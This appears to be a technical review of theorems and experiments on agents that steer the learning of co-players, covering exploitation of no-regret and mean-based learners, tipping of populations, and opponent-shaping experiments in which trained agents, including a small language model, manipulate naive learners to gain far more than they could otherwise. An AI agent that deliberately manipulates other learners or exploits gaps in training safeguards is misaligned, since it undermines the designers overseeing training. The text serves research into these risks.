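In round $t$, the optimizer plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. A *no-regret* learner has expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ whatever the other player does, so its regret per round goes to zero. Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mixture of its others. They prove that the optimizer can then average as close to $V$ as it likes against any no-regret learner over a long enough run. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg mixture in every round, tilted slightly so that the learner has a unique best response. Any other action lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can choose such actions in only a vanishing share of rounds.

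### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The optimizer can sometimes do better still by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues show this for *mean-based* learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. If one action trails another by more than $\gamma T$, the learner plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Fictitious play meets this condition, as do common no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past payoffs.

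Their example is the following game, again with the optimizer's payoff first. They let the 0.1 shrink as the run gets longer, but it is fixed here to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response by the learner gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

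Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, the learner follows fictitious play, and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table tracks the total each of the learner's actions would have earned, ignoring the tie in the first round.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
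| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid | 900 |

In the first half the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. Left keeps its lead for 50 rounds after the switch, and then the learner moves to Right. Mid is the best response to Bottom in every round of the second half, but the 500 rounds of Top lowered its total so much that it catches up only as the game ends. By then the optimizer has earned 2 points in each of 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. This average approaches 1 as the 0.1 shrinks toward zero.

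An optimizer that mixed Top and Bottom evenly throughout would have the same overall frequencies but earn about 0. The gain comes from the order of play, which the learner's totals do not reflect. Averaging makes the learner exploitable in this game. A learner that responded only to the previous round would have been safe, because Right is not the best response to either Top or Bottom alone.

The learner ends with no regret, because it has earned 0 in total and none of its three actions would have earned more if played throughout.

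Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a state that the optimizer can move, with one region of the state space for each action the learner might play. They also note that stretching every phase of a plan by the same factor leaves the optimizer's reward per round unchanged. A longer memory therefore doesn't reduce the gain per round for an optimizer patient enough to use it. But the optimizer does need longer phases, which matters if the agent discounts later episodes or receives credit for only a few of them.

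### When the optimizer can gain no more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues identify three conditions, each of which limits the optimizer to $V$ per round in the long run: the game is constant-sum, the learner has no swap regret, or the learner is no-regret and has only two actions.

**Constant-sum games.** In these games, which include zero-sum games, the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best fixed response to the optimizer's average play, $\bar\alpha$. Whatever the learner gets, the optimizer does not, so the optimizer's total is at most

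$$T\min_b u_O(\bar\alpha,b)+\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\le\;VT+\mathrm{Reg}(T).$$

In a constant-sum game, $V$ is also what the optimizer could guarantee itself without influencing anyone, so its gain from steering is at most the learner's regret. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses this bound to show that best-responding in each round is close to optimal.

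An optimizer can gain some surplus by steering a learner that responds to averages. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reports that earlier work found surpluses of at least order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds against learners that observe payoffs exactly. Noise in the learner's scores does not always remove them. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) traces the surplus to two sources. The time a learner takes to abandon poor actions yields about $1/\eta$ in total, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The learner's inertia when the optimizer alternates its play adds about $\eta T$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, both are of order $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 100 points, or 0.01 per round, up to constants that depend on the game.

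This guarantee does not cover fictitious play, because fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule can have constant regret per round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives the example of matching pennies, where the learner wins a point if the two choices match and the optimizer wins it if they differ. An optimizer that can predict the learner earns 1 per round, twice its Stackelberg value of 1/2.

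The optimizer can beat a fictitious player just by alternating. Suppose the learner starts with heads and chooses heads when the counts are tied. If the optimizer plays tails, then heads, then tails, and so on, then from the second round the learner always plays the move the optimizer has just switched away from. The newest move has a weight of only $1/t$, but the average stays so close to even that each move flips the learner's response. Robinson's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that both players use fictitious play. Hartline describes a remedy that gives each action a random head start in its total. If the learner redraws the head starts every round, it has vanishing regret even against an opponent that adapts.

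**No-swap-regret learners.** The learner in the Top-and-Bottom game had no regret about its actions overall, but it should have regretted the way it used one of them. If it had played Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 points more. *Swap regret* counts such mistakes:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ can replace each of the learner's actions with any other, wherever it occurs. A *no-swap-regret* learner keeps this sum growing more slowly than $T$. To see why that protects it, take all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$. With low swap regret, $b$ is close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in those rounds. The optimizer could have committed to that average from the start, so it earns about $V$ per round there at most. The same holds for each of the learner's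 other actions.

Hartline explains that when such a learner switches to Right in the Top-and-Bottom game, it starts a fresh tally for the rounds in which it plays Right. It sees only Bottom in those rounds, so Mid immediately looks better than Right and the plan fails.

**Learners with two actions.** With only two actions, any no-regret learner also has no swap regret. A swap can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange the two. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so it is small if they are. In real training an "action" is a whole policy, so learners rarely have only two.

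### How much protection these limits give

A cap at the Stackelberg value removes the benefit of influence only where the optimizer could get at least that much without influence, as in zero-sum games. In the game from Vundurthy and colleagues, the optimizer could more than double its payoff without exceeding the cap. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when two no-swap-regret learners play almost any game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one would do better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, though zero-sum games are an exception.

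Most checkpoint pools have been used in zero-sum or nearly zero-sum games, including StarCraft II, Dota 2, fighting games and simulated badminton. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent gains little by steering a good learner, with or without a pool. The lack of visible manipulation of future opponents in these systems is therefore weak evidence that pools would prevent it in a general-sum game, such as bargaining or sharing a resource.

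Forgetting old history does not fully protect a learner from manipulation either. Fikioris and colleagues consider projected online gradient ascent, which moves the learner's mixture a small step toward whatever currently has the highest payoff and has low regret over every stretch of the run, not just over the whole run. In a game with three actions per player, an optimizer that changes its play whenever the learner's mixture reaches a pure action gets about 1/2 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3. They note that low swap regret is sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary to prevent manipulation.

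Low swap regret can also be slow to protect the learner. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. When the optimizer plays Up, the learner earns $\varepsilon$ from Right and nothing from Left. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right if there is any chance of Up. But if $\varepsilon=0.01$, a learner that wrongly plays Left half the time has a swap regret of only 0.005 per round, while the optimizer earns 0.5. Hartline adds that games with several moves or hidden information need stronger conditions than low swap regret. Most of the games that developers train agents on have several moves, hidden information or both.

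### Finding out how to steer

The results so far assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. An agent in training usually has to discover what works, and averaging makes that harder. Brown and colleagues study an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs and finds the learner's best responses by trying out strategies. To test a strategy, the optimizer has to play it until the learner's history reflects it. Suppose the new strategy must fill nine tenths of the history. Each test then makes the history ten times as long, so an optimizer that starts after 100 rounds reaches round ten million after five tests.

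In some games, finding the Stackelberg strategy against a particular mean-based learner provably takes a number of rounds exponential in $M$, the number of actions the optimizer has. Polynomially many rounds are enough in the same games against any no-swap-regret learner. In games where an optimizer could find the strategy efficiently by asking for best responses directly, polynomially many rounds are also enough against learners with low regret over every stretch of play. Mean-based learners are therefore the slowest to study, although they are also the ones an informed optimizer can exploit beyond the Stackelberg value.

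Steering can be impossible without more information. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games in which the optimizer's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. Such a learner can use some of its allowed regret to hide its payoffs. The result depends on choosing the learner to suit the optimizer's method, so it doesn't show that ordinary learners are hard to steer. Brown and colleagues show that the optimizer can learn the Stackelberg strategy, though sometimes very slowly, when the learner keeps its regret low at every point in the run.

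The optimizer is also more likely to succeed if it knows something about the learner's update rule. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give methods for two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the better response to the last round, so the optimizer can use binary search to find the point at which the better response switches. In the other, the learner uses a known gradient-style rule with known step sizes, so the optimizer can infer the learner's payoffs from how its strategy changes. Self-play is probably closer to these cases than to the impossibility result, since the co-learner is often a copy trained by the same algorithm for the same reward.

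Even with full information, finding the best plan can be intractable. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. In their construction, the optimizer must prepare the learner's history before it can collect each reward, and preparing for one reward spoils certain others. Choosing which rewards to pursue is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network such that no two points in the set are linked.

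These worst-case results concern near-optimal plans in games that grow with the length of the run. They should give a designer little reassurance, because a profitable plan can be much simpler than an optimal one. For example, the optimizer in the Top-and-Bottom game changes its action once, and a Stackelberg mixture is easy to compute for a known game.

An optimizer has a weaker guarantee against several learners than against one. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action. It earns 0 when the learners match, and either 1 or −1 when they don't, depending on which learner chose which option. Its expected payoff is 0 at any Nash equilibrium between the learners. But the learners can also have no regret while cycling through both matching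 outcomes and the mismatch that gives the optimizer −1, in which case the optimizer averages −1/3.

D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark if the learners have no swap regret. This benchmark is the most the optimizer can get by committing to a strategy when the learners then settle into the stable pattern of joint play that is worst for it. Because the optimizer in the example has no choices to make, the example shows that coordination among learners can prevent it from getting its Stackelberg value, but not that its influence over each learner shrinks as the number of learners grows.

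### Averaging the learner's opponents or the agent's

These theorems all concern an agent whose partner responds to averages. An agent that itself trains against a fixed average of frozen policies cannot steer its opponents until the designer adds new policies, because playing Top for 500 rounds would not change the average.

Many training systems average on both sides, and the Top-and-Bottom game illustrates the combined effect. Suppose the learner responds to the optimizer's whole history as before, but the optimizer now plays each round against a policy drawn uniformly from the learner's history. The learner still switches to Right after round 550. In round 700, however, only 150 of the learner's 700 policies play Right, so the optimizer earns an average of about 0.43 instead of 2.

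The optimizer's total over the 1,000 rounds falls from 900 to about 240. It recovers some of the difference later, because the policies that play Right stay in the pool after the learner has moved on to Mid. If the optimizer keeps playing Bottom, its total peaks at about 420 around round 1,450, or 0.29 per round. Averaging the optimizer's opponents thus removes about two thirds of the gain per round that averaging the learner's opponents made possible.

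## Theorems on whether one player matters in a large population

A learner in a population plays against many others, so each opponent supplies only a small part of the learner's experience. Economists have long used this to justify assuming that players ignore their effect on what others learn. Several theorems now give conditions under which the assumption is justified, and training populations meet only some of those conditions.

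### The argument from random matching

Fictitious players are *myopic*, meaning that each picks the best action for the current round and ignores its effect on later rounds. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) uses the following game to show what a myopic player misses by not steering its opponent. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
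| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row 2 always gives the row player one point more than Row 1, so a myopic row player chooses Row 2. The column player then learns to choose Column 1, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player always chose Row 1 instead, it could steer a column player that uses fictitious play to Column 2 and get 3 per round.

Fudenberg and Kreps consider two defences of myopia and find neither satisfactory on its own. The first is that players discount the future heavily, but players have to play often to learn, which is hard to reconcile with heavy discounting. The second is that players believe their actions have little effect on what others do later, but a player has no good reason to think that its rivals, unlike itself, have stopped learning.

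They find myopia more convincing in a large population. They imagine 5,000 players in each role, where the same players rarely meet twice and nobody knows how a current opponent behaved before. They tell three versions of the story:

- One randomly chosen group plays at a time, and everybody sees what it did.
- Everybody plays at once in random groups, and everybody learns how often the population chose each action.
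- Everybody plays at once in random groups, and each player remembers only its own games.

The third version is the closest to a population of agents that each train on their own games. Suppose there are $N$ row players and $N$ column players. Each column player draws $1/N$ of its experience from the agent, and the agent meets each column player $1/N$ of the time. Let $g$ be what the agent would gain per game from its influence if it were the only row player. If the column players respond in proportion to their experience, the agent's total gain per game is

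$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1N\cdot\frac gN=\frac gN .$$

In the game above, $g$ is 2 because the move from Column 1 to Column 2 is worth two points to the row player. Choosing Row 1 gives up one point per game, so the agent nets +1 when $N=1$, 0 when $N=2$, and −0.8 when $N=10$.

The other two versions also give $1/N$. If everybody sees each group's play, all the agent's future opponents observe its move, but on average the agent makes only one in $N$ of the row choices they observe. If players learn only the overall frequencies, the agent accounts for $1/N$ of those.

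How large $N$ needs to be depends on the agent's patience. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, note that the argument requires a population that is large compared to the discount factor. For example, suppose the agent can give up one point once to change a column player for good, and gains two points whenever they meet again. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per episode, the expected gain is

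$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k=\frac{2\gamma}{N(1-\gamma)} .$$

The agent breaks even at $N=18$ if $\gamma=0.9$ and at $N=198$ if $\gamma=0.99$. As with checkpoint pools, an agent that doesn't discount makes a net gain at any population size if training lasts long enough. These figures are upper limits because few co-players would change permanently, since they also keep learning from everyone else.

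The argument also requires that co-players respond smoothly. *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (2013) studies games in which each payoff depends on the player's own action and on a summary of everyone's actions, such as a vote share. In a population of $n$, one player can often move such a summary by only about $1/n$. But the paper's results weaken if payoffs change steeply with the summary, because a small change in the summary can then have a large effect on payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps left open whether the intuition behind their stories had a firm formal basis.

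### How one player can tip a population

A best response changes abruptly at a threshold rather than in proportion to experience. In the game above, a column player moves to Column 2 only if more than a third of the row choices it has seen are Row 1, so a row player acting alone among four or more gains nothing in the long run. But if an agent pushes one co-player over the threshold, that co-player's new behaviour may push others over it too.

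Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, adds one rational player to a large population in which everyone else uses a form of fictitious play based on their own matches. Ellison finds that behaviour spreads by contagion, which sometimes gives the rational player an incentive to act nonmyopically. In two-player games with two actions each, contagion favours the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric coordination game, this is the equilibrium whose action is better against an opponent equally likely to take either action.

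Suppose a coordination game gives both players 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A player whose opponents have chosen A in a share $q$ of its games expects $2q$ from A and $1-q$ from B, so it switches to A once $q$ is over a third. Each round, 100 players meet in random pairs. One always plays A, and the others start with no experience and play B.

After the first round, the A-player's partner has seen only A and switches to A. In the second round, these two probably meet two players who have each seen B once. Those two have now seen A in half their games, so they switch too, making four A-players. In the third round, a player who meets A for the first time has seen it in exactly a third of its games, so it doesn't switch. By the end of the fourth round, the three converts have probably each seen one A and three Bs, so they go back to B. In a population of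 ten, though, four A-players are more than a third of the players, and A has a good chance of taking over.

The result is very different if the payoff for (A,A) is 10 instead of 2. The threshold falls to one in eleven, so seeing A once is enough to switch a player who has already seen B nine times. The number of A-players can then nearly double in each of the first ten rounds. In a population of 5,000, a rough calculation gives about 930 A-players after ten rounds. Many go back to B after round 12, because seeing A once is no longer enough, but about 500 remain, and by round 20 nearly everybody plays A. The rational player gives up one point whenever it meets a B-player in the early rounds, and later gains nine points per round.

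Spreading B is harder because A is the risk-dominant action. If everybody in the original game starts with A and one player always plays B, that player's first partner switches to B. But after the second round, that partner and the player it just met have each seen A once and B once, so both play A next.

The population becomes harder to tip as players gain experience. After 100 rounds of B, a player would need to see A more than 50 times in a row before switching. A lone A-player supplies only $1/(N-1)$ of each other player's observations, where $N$ now counts everyone. When $N$ is 5 or more, that share is too small to make the others switch, however long the A-player persists. Even if (A,A) has a payoff of 10, the share is too small when $N$ is 13 or more. An agent could therefore tip a population of 5,000 in its first rounds but be unable to tip a population of 13 later.

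It is unclear whether this opportunity closes in the same way during training. A learner with a constant learning rate weights new experience the same at the end of training as at the start, so it never becomes as settled as a fictitious player. But a single update usually averages over many games, so one meeting is unlikely to change a learner's behaviour. Learners that restart, such as AlphaStar's exploiters, are newcomers each time, though they don't start from scratch. Population-based training can also spread a behaviour directly, by copying the policy that has it.

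Some randomness in the learners' choices softens the threshold. In the models that Fudenberg and Takahashi study, players use a *smoothed best response*, which makes better actions more likely without always choosing the best one. One common form would have a player in the 2-and-1 coordination game choose A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(3q-1)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the response sharper. In a population of 100, one player supplies $1/99$ of another's observations. If a player's $q$ rises by that much from exactly a third, its probability of choosing A rises from 50% to about 58% when $\beta=10$, and to about 95% when $\beta=100$. The effect of one player is still of order $1/N$, but it is multiplied by the slope of the response. A theorem of Fudenberg and Takahashi has a similar condition. Players who see only their own matches come to hold the same beliefs if the population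 is large enough relative to that slope.

A policy trained in small gradient steps changes little in any one update, which resembles a low $\beta$. Over many updates, however, a learner in this game will still drift toward A or B, depending on which side of the threshold it is on.

### When matching is not uniform

The $1/N$ estimate assumes that any two players are equally likely to meet. Morris (2000) studies infinite populations in which each player interacts with only finitely many others and best-responds to their previous choices. In some of these populations, behaviour that starts with a finite group can spread to everyone.

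Suppose the players of the 2-and-1 coordination game stand in a line and each plays only its two neighbours. If one player always chooses A, each of its neighbours sees A half the time and switches to A. Their other neighbours then do the same, so A spreads one place in each direction per round, however long the line is. A line meets both conditions under which Morris finds that contagion is greatest: interaction is sufficiently uniform across the population, and the number of players within $k$ steps of a given player does not grow exponentially with $k$.

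Leagues also restrict who plays whom. If a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league faces the three main agents equally often, each main agent, together with its older copies, supplies about a third of the exploiter's experience, no matter how many players the league has saved. The relevant $N$ for a main agent's influence on an exploiter is then 3. A population with uniform random matching comes much closer to Fudenberg and Kreps's assumptions.

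### Why a large population can differ from an infinite one

Economists often simplify a large population by modeling it as a *continuum* of infinitely many players, each too small to affect anything. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines a paradox in this practice. Over repeated play, a model with finitely many players can have radically different equilibria from the continuum model, even if the number of players is very large.

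Corporate takeovers are one of their examples. A shareholder who cannot affect whether a takeover succeeds has no reason to sell for less than the shares will be worth afterwards. But a bidder could make an offer that lapses if anyone refuses it. With a finite number of shareholders, any one of them could then stop the takeover by refusing.

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives an example in which one agent's influence comes from others' reactions over time. Agents enter a population of $N$ at random times, each replacing one that leaves, and stay for one unit of time on average. On entry, each decides once and for all whether to contribute to a public good. Everyone's payoff is the share of the population that contributes, minus $c$ for contributors.

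Suppose newcomers see everyone's choices and contribute only if all the others do. As long as everyone contributes, a contributor gets $1-c$. If one newcomer free-rides, all later newcomers free-ride too, and the share that contributes falls as $e^{-t}$. With a discount rate of $r$, the first free rider's normalised payoff in a large population is about

$$(1+r)\int_0^\infty e^{-(1+r)t}\,e^{-t}\,dt=\frac{1+r}{2+r}.$$

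Contributing is therefore better if $c$ is less than $1/(2+r)$, which is about one half for a very patient agent. This holds for every population above a certain size. In a continuum, however, nobody would contribute, because one free rider would change nothing.

Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if players observe one another's actions with noise and the overall noise does not shrink too fast as the population grows. For example, suppose 10,000 players each have a 10% chance of being misread, independently of the others. The observed share of contributors then has a random error of about 0.003, while one player's choice changes the true share by only 0.0001. Nobody can reliably detect a single free rider, so players cannot make the whole population's behaviour depend on one. If the noise shrank faster than $1/N$, a single choice would eventually become detectable.

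### Forward-looking players with noisy observation

Iijima and Oyama prove a similar result for agents who look ahead. Their condition is that a small change in the population's behaviour changes the distribution of what a newcomer observes by at most a proportional amount. If $x$ and $x'$ are two possible mixes of actions in the population, and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_{x'}$ are the distributions of the signals that a newcomer receives, there must be a constant $L$ with

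$$\lVert\mu_x-\mu_{x'}\rVert_{TV}\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

where the left side measures how far apart the two distributions are. Under this condition, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a population size beyond which every equilibrium action is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for an agent who wrongly believes that its choice has no effect on the population. It follows that no agent in a large enough population chooses an action that is always worse than some other, such as contributing to the public good.

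The condition holds if each newcomer observes a random sample of $k$ agents. Training populations with random matching seem likely to meet it, since a learner usually encounters the others only in a limited number of games. The model fits these populations less well in other ways, since its agents choose only once, whereas co-learners keep updating.

The population may also need to be extremely large. Suppose each newcomer in the public-goods example samples ten agents and contributes only if all ten do. In a population of $N$, a single free rider appears in a given sample with probability of about $10/N$. But $N$ newcomers arrive per unit of time, so about ten of them see the free rider and copy it. If $y$ is the share of free riders, on average it follows

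$$\frac{dy}{dt}=1-(1-y)^{10}-y,$$

and at first it grows by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,000, per unit of time. From one free rider in 1,000, it reaches half the population after about 1.2 average lifetimes. From one in a million, it takes about 2.0. The original free rider has roughly a 30% chance of still being there in the first case and 14% in the second. Making the population a thousand times larger therefore only about halves the chance that the free rider suffers from the collapse it caused. The theorem still holds, because that chance goes to zero as $N$ grows, but it does so far more slowly than $1/N$.

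A population in which no individual matters can still reach a good outcome. Iijima and Oyama show that in coordination games with two actions, sufficiently patient agents have only one equilibrium if the noise is small and the population is large enough for that level of noise. In the 2-and-1 game, everyone chooses A in that equilibrium, and the population moves to A from any starting point without any player having to influence another. But in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is always the worse choice for a player without influence, so in this model a large population would not cooperate.

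### When others can recognise the agent

In Fudenberg and Kreps's stories, players do not know whom they are facing. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) drops this assumption for games between one large player and many small ones, and lets the large player observe each small player separately. It proves that the equilibria still approach those of a game with a continuum of small players as the number of small players grows, provided that the observations are noisy and the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded.

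The second condition matters because a player with enough actions could respond to each small player individually. With only a few actions, it has to respond to many players at once, so most of them make little difference to its choice.

A neural network can have a different response for every opponent it can recognise, whether by a label or by style of play. In effect, its number of actions grows with the population. If all $N$ co-players learn a separate response to the agent, each response depends only on how the agent behaves toward that co-player, and the agent meets one of these responses in every game. The agent could then eventually gain the full $g$ per game instead of $g/N$, though each co-player would need about $N$ times as many games to learn its response. Removing labels would help a designer meet the anonymity condition, but co-players could still recognise an agent with a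 distinctive style.

### How many players can be influential

In *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000) study how many players can matter to a collective outcome, such as which of two conventions a population adopts. They define a player's influence as the largest difference its action can make to the expected outcome, given how the others play, and call a player *α-pivotal* if its influence exceeds $\alpha$. They prove that the number of α-pivotal players has an upper limit that does not depend on population size. The limit holds for every way of turning individual actions into an outcome, and majority rule attains it.

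Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, give a short proof for the simplest case. Each of $n$ players independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome $f$ is a number between −1 and 1. A player's effect $E_i$ is the difference between the expected outcomes when the player chooses 0 and when it chooses 1. Let $b_i$ be 1 if player $i$ chooses 0 and −1 if it chooses 1. Reversing the labels where necessary makes every difference positive, so for any $k$ of the players,

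$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^k E_i=\mathbb E\Bigl[f\sum_{i=1}^k b_i\Bigr]\le\sqrt k .$$

The inequality holds because $f$ is never larger than 1 in size, and the sum of $k$ independent terms of ±1 is typically about $\sqrt k$. If all $k$ players have an effect greater than $\alpha$, the left side is more than $k\alpha/2$, so

$$k<\frac{4}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, fewer than 400 players can be pivotal, even in a population of a million. Taking all $n$ players at once also shows that the average effect is at most $2/\sqrt n$.

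This average can be much larger than the $1/N$ estimate. In a majority vote among 101 players who choose at random, each has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with the $1/N$ estimate of about 1%. If the vote settles a convention worth two extra points to the agent in each of the next 100 episodes, an 8% chance of deciding it is worth about 16 points, and the agent might well give up a point or more for that chance. An agent that is only one of a hundred players may therefore have reason to influence the others when the population is near a threshold and the result will last.

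The bound requires players' choices to be independent. Gradwohl and colleagues require only that any two players' choices be independent, and show that at most $8/(p\alpha^2)$ players are then pivotal. Under their definition, a player is pivotal if, with probability greater than $p$, its choice shifts the expected outcome by more than $\alpha$. Becker's *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* obtains a similar bound under the same condition. Gradwohl and colleagues also show that if any $2m$ players choose independently, removing some set of at most $8m/(p\alpha^2)$ players leaves no pivotal group of $m$ or fewer.

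The limit fails without independence between pairs. If all players always make the same choice, the whole outcome can be predicted from any one player's choice, so every player counts as pivotal, even though that player may not cause the others' choices. In self-play among copies that share parameters, however, the effect is causal, because changing the parameters changes every copy. Adding more copies therefore does not dilute influence as adding separately trained agents would. Population-based training also reduces independence each time it copies a strong learner.

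Another condition is that the player acts without knowing what the others have chosen. Gradwohl and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on whether an odd or even number of players choose 1. Any player could reverse the outcome by changing its choice, yet every player's effect is zero, because a player that doesn't know the others' choices can't tell which outcome its own choice will produce. An agent that could observe the others first would control the outcome. Similarly, an agent that could tell when a population was close to a threshold could save its effort for that moment.

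The populations that developers train are also small by the standards of these theorems. Experiments on shaping several co-players at once have used only three to five. With AlphaStar's 12 learners, the bound on the average effect is about 0.58 out of a possible 2, so each learner could still have considerable influence even if the league met every other condition.

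## Experiments in which agents shape learning co-players

The theorems describe what an agent could gain by influencing learners, but not whether a trained agent would learn to do so. In two-player experiments, trained agents do learn this, and their gains are large. Most of these experiments reward the agent for what happens in later episodes, unlike ordinary self-play. They therefore measure how much an agent gains from the cross-episode channel when it has both a reason and an opportunity to use it.

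### How researchers train a shaper

Many recent experiments use *model-free* shaping, in which the agent needs no model of its co-player's learning rule. Training consists of many trials. In the version from Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, called SHAPER, a trial runs as follows:

1. The researchers draw a new co-player, which has yet to learn the game.
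2. The shaper and the co-player play one episode.
3. The co-player updates its policy to raise its own reward per episode. The shaper's parameters stay fixed, but it keeps its memory of the episode.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of episodes.
5. The shaper updates its parameters to raise its total reward over the whole trial, and its memory resets.

This design gives the shaper credit for later episodes and lets it practise the same manipulation many times, because it meets a fresh co-player in every trial. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* argues that such resets are unrealistic when the opponents' interests partly conflict with the agent's. In a normal self-play run, a co-player passes through each stage of learning only once, although exploiters that restart, like AlphaStar's, are a partial exception.

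In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners each ended at −2.0 points per round. SHAPER averaged −0.1 against a naive learner, which got −2.8. SHAPER can also benefit both agents. In a grid-world version of the dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. SHAPER scored 22.4 per episode and its co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. Early in a trial, SHAPER picked up most of the "defect" tokens. This left the co-player with "cooperate" tokens, and it learned to cooperate from the rewards it got for using them.

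High scores against a beginner do not always reflect shaping. In another grid game, where agents compete for coins, Khan and colleagues found that a practised shaper could suppress a beginner's learning by taking every coin before the beginner could reach any. They recommend checking that a beginner can still learn when it faces a competent agent that was not trained to shape.

### Language models as shapers and learners

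Garcia Segura and colleagues used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, for the language-model version of this design described earlier. Both players see the rules and the outcome of the last round. The shaper also sees a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far in the trial, which serves as its memory across episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average scores per round:

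| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. The co-player could have secured at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so a best-responding co-player would never get less, which caps the shaper's Stackelberg value at about 3.67. The shaper got more than its Stackelberg value, as the optimizer did in the Top-and-Bottom game.

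The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the rest. It is unclear why the co-player did not go back to defecting. One plausible reason is that by then it cooperated almost every time, so it had little experience of what defection would earn. In a separate test, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that models with nearly deterministic starting policies sometimes did not change at all until given an incentive to explore. The scores come from the end of training, so the co-player might have recovered in a longer run.

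The result for matching pennies is more surprising, because an agent can gain little by steering a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game like this one. But this co-player had high regret. It averaged −0.99, whereas always choosing heads would have averaged about 0 against the same moves, since the shaper won about equally often with heads and with tails. The researchers had also cut the co-player's learning rate tenfold for this game, because naive learners settled on predictable choices at the usual rate. The shaper's learning rate was more than twice as high. Its success may therefore be due as much to a slow, predictable opponent as to any influence over that opponent's learning. But SHAPER scored 0.9 in the same game against a different kind of learner, so the theoretical limit on steering in zero-sum games seems to give little protection to the simple learners used in these experiments.

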